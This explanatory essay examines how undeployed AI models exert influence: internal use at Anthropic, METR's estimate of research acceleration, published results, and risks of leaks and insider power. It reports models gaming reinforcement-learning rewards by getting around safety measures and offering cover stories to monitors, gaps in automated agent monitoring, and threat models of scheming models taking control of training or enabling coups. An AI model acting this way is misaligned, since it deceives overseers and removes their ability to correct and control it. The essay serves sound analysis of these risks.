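# How much influence an AI model has before it is deployed

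## What an undeployed model is and how it can have influence

Developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train large AI models by running huge amounts of text, and later many practice tasks, through a neural network and adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. These numbers, called weights, are the model, so anyone who copies them has the model. The developer can keep the weights on its own machines for as long as it likes. Most people encounter a model only after the company releases it, either by opening a service built on it to the public or by putting the weights online for download. A held model is a trained model that its developer has not offered to the public, even if the company's own staff use it.

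Developers keep nearly every model undeployed for a while, and some permanently. An undeployed model can still write software for its developer, be stolen, break out of a test environment, or alarm investors, rivals and governments that have never used it. How large these effects are, and how much of them the model itself causes, has become a practical question because the leading companies now hold models stronger than the ones they sell. Researchers who study nuclear weapons face an older version of this question, since states sometimes react to a bomb that a neighbour could build but has not.

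### From training to release

After training, a model can go through four stages. At first it may sit in storage and be run only for testing. Its developer may then put it to internal use, where the company's own staff and systems use it for work such as writing code or running research. The next stage is restricted access, when selected outside organisations can use the model but the public cannot, and the last is public release.

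A company has a fair idea of how capable a model will be even before training ends. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and during the reinforcement learning that follows, it practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls this loss an excellent research tool because it lets a lab forecast a model's strength.

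Many models are never released. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (14 August 2026) covers two models that the company has held back, Model 1 and Model 2. According to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 1 is broadly similar to models Anthropic already had, and the company does not expect to deploy it widely even among its own staff. Model 2 is stronger, and staff use it heavily, but Anthropic had no plans to release it. The company told Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), that it routinely trains "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release", and that Model 2 was one of them.

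### Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access

The best-known held model so far is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which went through most of the stages in public view in spring 2026.

- 26 March: Fortune reported that Anthropic had left a draft blog post about the model in a publicly searchable data store. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, obtained the company's confirmation that the model existed and that a small group of early-access customers was already trying it.
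- 7 April: Anthropic announced the model together with its decision not to make it public, as Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* records. Selected organisations got access under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had tools of similar strength. The programme began with about 20 organisations and grew to about 150, according to Forrest (2026), in *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released*. In a risk report that month Anthropic disclosed that its own staff already used the model heavily for coding and for generating data.
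- 28 May: Anthropic said that stronger safeguards would let it offer models of this class to all customers within weeks, a plan that made the news in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026).
- 9 June: Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave trusted partners a version with fewer restrictions, Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 passes some risky requests to an older model.
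- 12 June: the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. The company could not reliably tell them from other users and suspended both models for everyone. By September a successor, Fable 5.1, was on general offer.

The first general release came 75 days after the leak, and the released model was closely related to the leaked one. Anthropic later published the same pretraining loss for Mythos Preview and Fable 5, which suggests that both came from one pretraining run.

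Mythos Preview was "undeployed" between April and June in the sense that the public could not use it, start-ups could not build products on it, and criminals could not simply open an account. But the Glasswing partners did have access, and Forrest describes them as together controlling a large majority of the critical infrastructure in the United States. They include banks, software makers and communications companies. When such a firm fixes a flaw, everyone who relies on its software benefits, though most of them will never have used the model. Giving a few dozen well-placed organisations access may therefore have more effect than releasing a weaker model to everyone.

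The line between held and released models is even harder to draw for Fable 5.1 and its sibling Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes them as one model with two levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is open only to members of trusted access programmes for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. The same weights are therefore both released and under restricted access, and Anthropic withholds only certain uses of them. A model available only under restricted access still counts as held, since the public can't use it, but much of its influence comes through outside users, as a released model's does.

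### Why companies hold models

Testing accounts for part of the delay. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, a guest essay published by AI Frontiers in August 2025, says companies normally spend months on safety tests, evaluation and refinement before releasing a model. At the time, OpenAI had a model that had achieved gold-medal results on the problems of the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, and it was not going to release the model for months. Cost can also delay release. Anthropic wrote in the leaked draft that Mythos was expensive to run and not yet ready for general use. The main reason Anthropic gave for keeping Mythos Preview from the public was danger, because a model that finds and exploits software flaws better than nearly all human experts is as useful to an attacker as to a defender.

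A company may also keep a model internal to protect its competitive advantage. Once a model can do the work of engineers and researchers, selling access to it helps the company's rivals. The AI Frontiers essay gives the example of a coding assistant, trained on Google's proprietary data, that only Google's own engineers may use. Outsiders often cannot tell which motive applies. For Model 2, thezvi suggests that Anthropic may have specialised it for internal tasks, may think it too dangerous to release, or may worry that releasing it would speed up other developers.

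How much an undeployed model does depends partly on why the company is holding it back. A version held back because nobody wants it as a product may do almost nothing, while one kept to give the company an advantage is presumably used heavily inside the company.

By late 2026, some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI thought that safety concerns alone would keep their companies' strongest models from being released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believe their employers can safely release their most powerful internal models, which have proved difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. They gave two technical reasons. First, reinforcement learning rewards a model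 for passing tests, and as models improve they get better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include getting around safety measures. Second, researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the newest models show less of it, and some have produced a cover story for the people monitoring them.

Some staff want the companies to keep future top models internal permanently and offer the outside world products built on them. Others want the companies to stop training new models altogether.

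OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson disputed a premise of the debate, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said that the company's responsibility starts in training and extends to its own use of models, and that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Mills' sources are anonymous and the article contains no measurements, so it is good evidence that the debate is happening but weaker evidence about who is right. Releases had also continued. According to the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic released a new flagship model, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November.

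### How far ahead held models are

For a long time outsiders had only hints about the gap between released and internal models. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's Kaplan published figures for both, in reply to OpenAI's chief scientist, who had released OpenAI's loss data and proposed that labs limit training by loss. Kaplan gave each model's pretraining loss, where lower is better, and its score on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of the post.

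| Model | Date (2026) | Status | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June | released | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | released | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | released | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | August | held | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model | September | held | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model | November | held | 0.225 | 186.3 |

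The November internal model, the strongest that Anthropic uses in-house, leads the best released one by 6.9 points. Between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November, Anthropic's best public score rose by 9.5 points, or about 1.9 a month. At that pace, the lead is worth roughly three and a half months. The release dates are consistent with this estimate. In early December, more than two months after the September internal model, Anthropic had still released nothing that matched it. But released models can also overtake unreleased ones. The August internal model scored lower than Opus 5.5, which customers could use by September.

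In *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Lifland (2026) compared the gap to the step between two successive releases, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. A commenter replied that the November score was on trend, since an Opus model improving at the same rate would have reached about 185 by mid-November. On this reading, the held model is just the next release before its deployment.

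OpenAI's position looks similar, since its loss data also include an unreleased model. According to 机器之心, that model has a loss of 0.732 on a set of OpenAI's own code, compared with 0.761 for the released GPT-6.2 Astra. Cotra and Denain (2026) examined the loss data for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, and estimate that loss has recently fallen by about 0.156 a year. At that rate, the difference between the two models is a little over two months of progress. This figure is rough because loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds after pretraining.

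The apparent size of the gap depends heavily on how it is measured, most clearly for Model 2. Anthropic, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), called Model 2 a "noticeable improvement" on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, though a smaller leap than Mythos Preview had been. On the general index, Model 2 led Mythos 5 by only about 1.5 points (on an earlier version of the scale, not comparable with the December scores), which thezvi equates with about a month of progress. 吕 (2026) noted in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the margin of error was wide.

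Model 2 solved 62.8% of CoBench, a set of 449 real problems from Anthropic's research and engineering. Mythos 5 solved 50.3% and the older Mythos Preview 54.8%. Anthropic estimates that a system able to replace its technical staff entirely would need at least 85%. Since Mythos 5 did worse than its predecessor, differences of four or five points probably mean little, but Model 2's 12.5-point lead over Mythos 5 is harder to explain as noise. thezvi guesses that Anthropic deliberately left many general skills out of Model 2 because of its purpose. If so, a general index understates how capable unreleased models are at the work they do before release. That may be part of what Mills' sources meant when they called the unreleased models "far more powerful" than the public ones, which a lead of a few months on the index does not obviously support.

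The gap between a company's unreleased and released models is different from its lead time, which is the number of months until someone else has an equivalent model. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 on Anthropic's index, about ten points below Anthropic's November internal model. But Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's models in the public set-up, and it had no score for OpenAI's unreleased model. Two companies that each keep their best models internal cannot easily tell which of them is ahead.

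### Influence as a difference between two worlds

A model's influence is the difference between the world with that model and the world in which its developer never trained it. If Anthropic had never trained Model 2, its staff would have written code with Mythos 5 or another exploratory version, and the computing power would have gone into something else. Model 2's influence is therefore only the difference it made compared with those substitutes. This definition also excludes the company's own influence. If a rival fears the models Anthropic could build next year, it would fear them even if Model 2 had never been trained, so that fear isn't part of Model 2's influence.

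An undeployed model can have direct effects, such as the code it writes for its developer, without any outsider knowing that it exists. Effects through belief occur because outsiders think the model exists, whether or not it does. One event can produce both. Mills recounts that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Any mathematician can now build on the theorem, even one who has never heard of Claude, which is a direct effect. If a rival developer hears what the model can do and speeds up work on its own next model, that is an effect through belief.

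A little notation makes the split exact. Let Y(m, b) stand for some outcome, say the speed of a rival's research. Here m is 1 if the model exists and 0 if it does not, and b is 1 if outsiders believe in it and 0 if they do not. If outsiders believe in the model only because it exists, its whole influence is

Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)] + [Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)].

The bracket after the equals sign is the direct effect, and the last bracket is the effect through belief. If outsiders would have believed that such a model existed anyway, perhaps because they assume every leading company has one, then the proper comparison is with Y(0,1), and the model's influence shrinks to Y(1,1) − Y(0,1). Outsiders may react just as strongly as before, but the model no longer causes that reaction.

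### Five cases

Belief and use vary separately, which gives four kinds of held model, and a fifth case has no model in it at all.

1. Nobody outside knows of the model and nobody inside uses it. It can still have taught its makers something, tied up computers that had other work to do, and exposed the company to theft or to an accident under test. Model 1 was probably close to this before August 2026.
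2. Nobody outside knows of the model, but staff use it. All its influence is direct. Model 2 was in this position until Anthropic described it on 14 August. Competitors might have noticed Anthropic moving faster without knowing why.
3. Outsiders know of the model and nobody uses it. Apart from the risks and lessons that any stored model brings, everything depends on what outsiders believe, including how strong they think it is. Model 1 came near this after August and caused little stir, since Anthropic had described it as much like its existing models.
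4. Outsiders know of the model and staff use it. Mythos Preview was here from April, and Anthropic's November internal model has been since 4 December. The two kinds of effect run together and can work against each other, as when a model speeds up its owner while the news of it spurs on everyone else.
5. People believe in a model that does not exist. Whatever they do as a result comes from the belief alone.

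Real models are harder to classify than this, because people can know about a model to different degrees. A government or a partner firm may know of a model months before the public does. Anthropic begins *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* by admitting that the world cannot currently see what happens inside AI companies. Even outsiders with unusual access can pass on only part of what they learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studies how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Someone who can see so little will struggle to tell a model in heavy use from an idle one, and may well react to both in the same way.

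People may rarely believe in a wholly imaginary model, but exaggeration has much the same effect. The headline of *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026), published by the Chinese outlet 新智元, likens Model 2 to a privately hoarded nuclear weapon, but the article puts its lead over Mythos 5 at a point and a half. A reader who stopped at the headline came away believing in a model stronger than Model 2, which nobody had built. When some share prices fell after the Mythos leak in March, most investors had little more to go on than press reports of a draft blog post, so a good forgery might have caused just as large a fall.

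## Use of the model inside the company that built it

Once staff start using an unreleased model, it helps them build its successor, which speeds up the company's research. It can also produce results that the company publishes, such as mathematical proofs, and it may give the people who control it power that no outsider can check. The evidence is strongest for the speedup in research, because outside evaluators have studied one company's records.

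### How a model speeds up AI research

AI researchers work in a loop. They think of a better training method, write the code to try it, run an experiment on a cluster of chips, and use the results to decide what to try next. A model that writes good code shortens the time between the idea and the experiment. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to implement, and that they try far more ideas with AI help. Newer models can also repeat the loop on their own for a while. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a METR test in which Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what the test could measure.

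In April 2026 Anthropic published a demonstration in which it gave nine Claude agents an open-ended problem in AI safety research and left them to propose hypotheses, run experiments and share findings in a common forum. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the agents closed 97% of the performance gap they were working on, using 800 hours of combined work and roughly $18,000 of computing power. Two human researchers had closed 23% in a week. However, the agents were given a problem with a score to improve. A lot of research has no such score, and choosing the problem is often the hard part.

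The Decoder reported that in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers shipped on average eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that went into production. Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much of the gain could be real. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every piece of research needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. Even if coding took no time, they could do at most twice as much research and would have no use for more than twice as much code. Under these assumptions, an eightfold rise in code is possible only if much of the new code is padding. If the new code is instead as useful as the old, a researcher's output more than doubles in every standard economic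 model that Kwa tried. That assumption is very uncertain, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A researcher who gets twice as much done doesn't necessarily make the company's models improve twice as fast. METR tried to measure the pace of improvement directly, and published the result on 5 November 2026. A small METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, AI use and computing power. These details come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask for or receive access to the models.

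METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR needed a date for each model to place unreleased and released models on the same timeline, and one of the most useful was the day most Anthropic employees got access. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

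Adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised this estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi, and RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The internal models make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, a view that the public models alone still allow.

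The confidence interval understates the uncertainty, since it covers only the noise in each model's score. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The estimate was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow for a period before late 2025, which may make the later rise look steeper than it should.

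METR's overall judgement draws on more than the index. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks (those with a clear goal and a gradable result), but would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic redacted much of the remaining support for this judgement, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to METR, the company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

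Readers therefore have to trust METR more than they would a study they could check. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. In METR's favour, the result surprised its staff, who, according to Mowshowitz, had not expected a substantial acceleration.

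Anthropic's public statement was more cautious than its private one. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but also said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR used numbers from that version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

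The wording matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for this kind of acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

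A company can speed up for reasons other than AI, such as hiring. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If Anthropic's pace had doubled, for example, it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

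Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the 80% gives AI too much credit. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test has a strong reason to give them more. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research, in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

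If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the resulting growth and compute for 45%. Multiplying METR's 80% by labour's 55% gives 44% as AI's share of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute doesn't establish how fast compute for experiments grew, since a company can shift chips towards experiments without making its main training runs grow any faster.

How much this objection matters depends on why Anthropic's research compute grew. If Anthropic ran more experiments because AI had given its researchers more to test, then comparing the worlds with and without AI gives AI credit for those experiments too, minus whatever the chips would otherwise have been used for. But if Anthropic would have expanded its research compute anyway, Tadepalli is right to subtract that part. The split also matters to regulators, because if experiments need compute, a limit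 on research compute would slow the company down even if its AI kept improving. Tadepalli favours rules of that kind.

None of these figures separates the effect of unreleased models from that of released ones. Anthropic's staff also use models that anyone can buy, and would still have those if the company had no unreleased models. Unreleased models must therefore account for less of the acceleration than AI as a whole does, but nobody has published a measurement of their share.

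### What Anthropic publishes about its own research

In September 2026 Anthropic released three sets of internal figures in its document on the pace of AI development. 박 (2026) summarises them for a Korean developers' forum in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*.

| What Anthropic measured | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AI research work that Claude leads | 26% | August 2026 |
| Work in which Claude at least collaborates | over 90% | August 2026 |
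| Work that Claude does fully autonomously | 0% | August 2026 |
| Agent activity that passes through a monitor | 100% | August 2026 |
| Share that the monitoring system blocks | 0.002% | August 2026 |
| Cases that humans review | about 50 a week | August 2026 |
| Research compute spent on safety | 6% | 13–20 July 2026 |
| Compute for AI-led research spent on safety | 12% | 13–20 July 2026 |

Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that an AI "leads" when it makes the more consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take. A model does the grading, though, and 박 notes that an outside check would need a third party, or another company's model, to test that model.

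Software does nearly all the monitoring of Anthropic's internal agents. The company's busiest platform alone had about 30,000 agents running at once, and humans reviewed about one case a week for every 600 of them. Full coverage means only that the agents' actions pass through a monitor. The monitor may still miss bad behaviour, and Anthropic has yet to show outsiders how often the monitor recognises such behaviour. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in a similar monitoring system at OpenAI during a three-week exercise.

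Anthropic presents compute as the easiest of these inputs to verify, but nobody outside the company has verified it. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through METR's stay, before METR reached a conclusion. The 6% figure, which covers a single week, is therefore Anthropic's own.

### Partial automation and the race between companies

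A simple formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, shows why very fast AI help can produce a modest overall speed-up. Let p be the share of the original working time that AI can speed up, and let s be how many times faster that part becomes. A job that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − p) + p/s, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If AI makes eight months of the work in a ten-month project ten times faster, then p = 0.8 and s = 10. Those eight months shrink to 0.8 of a month, the other two stay the same, and the project takes 2.8 months, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even an infinitely fast AI could not make the project more than 5 times faster, because the other two months would remain.

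The formula helps to reconcile a large speed-up reported by staff with a much smaller one for the whole company. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff said that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report, partly because people find it hard to judge such things accurately. But if the staff were right about the tasks they had in mind (s = 12), the company as a whole would move twice as fast if those tasks made up about 55% of the old work (p ≈ 0.55).

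The same calculation can be applied to the automation figures, assuming that shares of work are roughly shares of time. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time, the company would be only 1.35 times as fast as without Claude, so much of any doubling in speed must come from the collaborative work. To double the company's speed by helping with 90% of the work, AI would have to make that work about 2.25 times as fast on average, which seems a modest speedup for the tools that Anthropic's staff describe.

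Researchers disagree about how much faster people have to work before progress doubles. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at around five times, and estimates that it would be about eight under a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Anthropic had said that a doubling would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it was then observing. On that earlier view, METR's estimate for October would have been very hard to reach so soon. The formula can also mislead because it assumes that people do the same work as before, only faster. Anthropic's researchers now run experiments they would once have skipped, and some presumably pay off.

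A company that works faster than its rival builds a lead over time. This lead can be measured in rival-months, where one rival-month is the progress the rival makes in a month. At twice the rival's speed, the company makes 12 rival-months of progress in six months while the rival makes six, so it gains six rival-months of lead. In general, the gain is (v − 1) × t, where v is the company's speed divided by the rival's and t is the time in months. Over six months, the company gains 1.8 rival-months if v is 1.3 and 12 if v is 3.

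METR's estimate of 2, however, compares Anthropic with its own past. It does not measure v, because other developers have AI too. Suppose, for illustration, that the models on public sale make everyone 1.6 times as fast as before, and that an unreleased model makes its owner twice as fast as before. The owner then works 1.25 times as fast as its rivals and gains 1.5 rival-months in half a year. If the company had released the model, its rivals could have used it as well. Both sides would then work at twice their former speed, and the gap would stop growing.

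Withholding a model can thus increase its effect on the race between AI developers, while denying everyone else its benefits. The company's advantage lasts only until a competitor has an equally strong model, even an unreleased one.

### Results published from held models

A company can publish some of what a model produces internally without releasing the model. A proof or an attack on a cipher is as useful to a reader who has never used the model as it is to the model's owner. Outsiders can also check it, unlike METR's redacted evidence. Besides the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Anthropic published at least three such results in the second half of 2026, and they changed quite different things.

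The largest theoretical result concerns 3-SAT, a basic logic problem. The input is a list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables, and the task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies all of them. With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible choices. Algorithms faster than brute force have long existed, but their running time still grew exponentially with n, which was unavoidable under the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. An internal Claude model had found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

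Computer scientists had assumed the hypothesis, or a stronger version that has also been refuted, to show that many other problems are hard. Those results have now lost their support. Less has changed in practice so far, because an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than every exponential can still be too slow to be practical. The refutation also leaves open whether P equals NP, the broader question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve.

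It is unclear how much of this can be credited to Anthropic's model, because OpenAI released its own AI-made refutation on 26 October. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a computer-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Without the Claude model, the theorem would still have been proved that same month. Measured against what would have happened without it, the model had almost no influence on the field, although it did what mathematicians had failed to do.

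The second result concerns an old suspicion about internet encryption. Much of that encryption relies on elliptic curves, and the US National Security Agency supplied the "seed" numbers behind several widely used ones without explaining where they came from. Some people feared that the agency had tried seeds until one produced a curve that only it could break. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026) describes how an internal Claude model traced the seeds, in under half an hour, to an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. That origin leaves much less room for the agency to have chosen the seeds deliberately.

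Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result. It changed how much reason people had to distrust the software they were already using, though no software had to change. The bounty had gone unclaimed until then, so the answer probably came sooner because of the model.

The attack on HAWK had the most immediate practical consequence. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Breaking a key with k bits of strength takes about 2ᵏ steps, so halving k reduces the number of steps to its square root. The search took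 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. Nobody had deployed the scheme, so the attack harmed no users and may have protected many future ones. Mythos Preview was publicly known by then, and selected partners were also using it. But Anthropic chose to spend the 60 hours on this target and to publish the result. Outsiders learn only about the results a company chooses to disclose, so it is hard for them to judge how much the models it holds back find in total.

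### Power for insiders

If Anthropic had kept quiet about the weakness in HAWK and the scheme had become a standard, only a few Anthropic staff would have known about a weakness in software around the world. Two reports from 2025 discuss the broader concern that an unreleased model could give a small group power over everyone else.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Apollo Research, 2025) describes how a model used inside the company can differ from one on sale. The internal model may have weaker safeguards and wider permissions, such as the right to modify the company's code. Access may be limited to certain teams or executives, and other AI systems may be among its users. The company can also use it for the most valuable work, above all AI research.

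In this argument, the model then helps to build a better model, which takes over as the researcher and builds a better one still. Because the company releases none of them, outsiders don't see how far the process has gone. Apollo Research calls the result an "internal intelligence explosion" and describes two ways it could end badly. If one of the models is scheming, or covertly pursuing its own goals, it could gain some control over the company's systems and the training of its successors. Alternatively, the models could stay obedient and give the company economic and political power to rival a state's. A small group inside the company, or a single person, might then use the models to overthrow a government.

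The full report, by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), also predicts that automated research will produce a "winner takes all" contest, in which the company furthest ahead is best able to extend its lead. Companies may therefore offer less to outsiders. The report reviews laws that might cover internal use, and proposes that companies set rules on who may use their strongest models and that they share key facts about those models with governments.

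*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, starts from the history of coups. Anyone who wants to seize a country has so far needed help from many people, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Once AI can do their jobs, a leader may no longer need their consent. The report describes three ways this could happen. The AI systems in an army or government could openly obey one leader. Insiders could build a hidden loyalty into a model, which might pass it on to its successors. A few people could have exclusive access to AI that outdoes the best human experts at things like strategy, weapons design and hacking.

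Of the dangers Forethought describes, only exclusive access depends on withholding the model. Robots that obey one general pose a danger only once they are deployed, and a hidden loyalty is most useful to whoever planted it if governments and armies adopt the model. Wide release is therefore a remedy for exclusive access, but it could spread hidden loyalties unless outsiders can audit the model.

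Both arguments depend on AI research running far ahead of the outside world. Whether it can depends on how much research speeds up when labour becomes abundant but compute does not. The table gives two estimates. The middle column uses Amdahl's law and assumes that a fifth of the work, such as waiting for experiments, cannot be sped up. The last column uses Greenblatt's formula with compute held fixed, and covers only software progress.

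| Speed-up of research labour | A fifth of the work stays slow | Greenblatt's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 5 times | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 10 times | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| 100 times | 4.8 | 12.6 |
| No limit | 5 | no limit |

The middle and last columns nearly agree up to a tenfold speed-up, then diverge. In the middle column, an intelligence explosion stalls at five times the old pace. In the last column, better thinking keeps making up for scarce experiments, for instance by choosing them more cleverly. METR found an acceleration of about 2, which is consistent with both models, so we can't use it to determine which will hold later.

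*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. This is evidence for the loop Apollo Research describes, though Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis. One explanation, based on Tadepalli's argument, is that the company can run more experiments when they are in short supply by moving chips to research. But chips are limited, and those moved to research can no longer serve customers. If compute stays scarce while AI labour becomes cheap, influence inside the company should pass to whoever allocates the chips.

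With some 30,000 agents running and about 50 human reviews a week, human review can't be slowing Anthropic's research much at present. More review would slow it, but the company decides how much to do, and a leader trying to seize power would be unlikely to choose more. The company's continued need for its staff is a stronger limit than review. In August, Claude did none of Anthropic's research fully autonomously, and Model 2 fell well short of the CoBench score that Anthropic thinks a model would need to replace its technical staff.

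That limit may not last. METR's interviewees described "signs of life" that suggest AI could soon make significant contributions to model training on its own. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and concluded that near-full automation by the end of 2027 is plausible. His projection assumes that the last and hardest tasks will be automated as steadily as the easier ones were.

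Apollo Research's claim that a company could amass power undetected has held up less well so far. Anthropic gave METR access, and it publishes scores for models that it doesn't sell. The leading companies also still release strong models, though Stix and colleagues thought they might stop. But outsiders know most of this because Anthropic agreed to tell them, and the company decided what to redact. Its own workforce is the check it controls least. For instance, people familiar with the internal debates told Mills about the unreleased models. A company that had automated its research would have far fewer people who could disclose such information.

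## Leaks, theft and accidents during testing

A model can affect outsiders against its developer's wishes before it is deployed. Staff can talk to reporters about it, outsiders can break in and use it or copy its weights, and the model itself can attack other people's computers during training or testing. These events differ in what the developer can undo afterwards.

| Event | What outsiders get | What the company can undo |
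|---|---|---|
| Leak of information | Knowledge of the model or of how the company built it | Nothing, though the knowledge loses value as other models catch up |
| Unauthorised use | Answers from the model | It can cut off access, but users keep the answers they have |
| Theft of weights | The model itself | Nothing, since the thief can copy it and strip out its safeguards |
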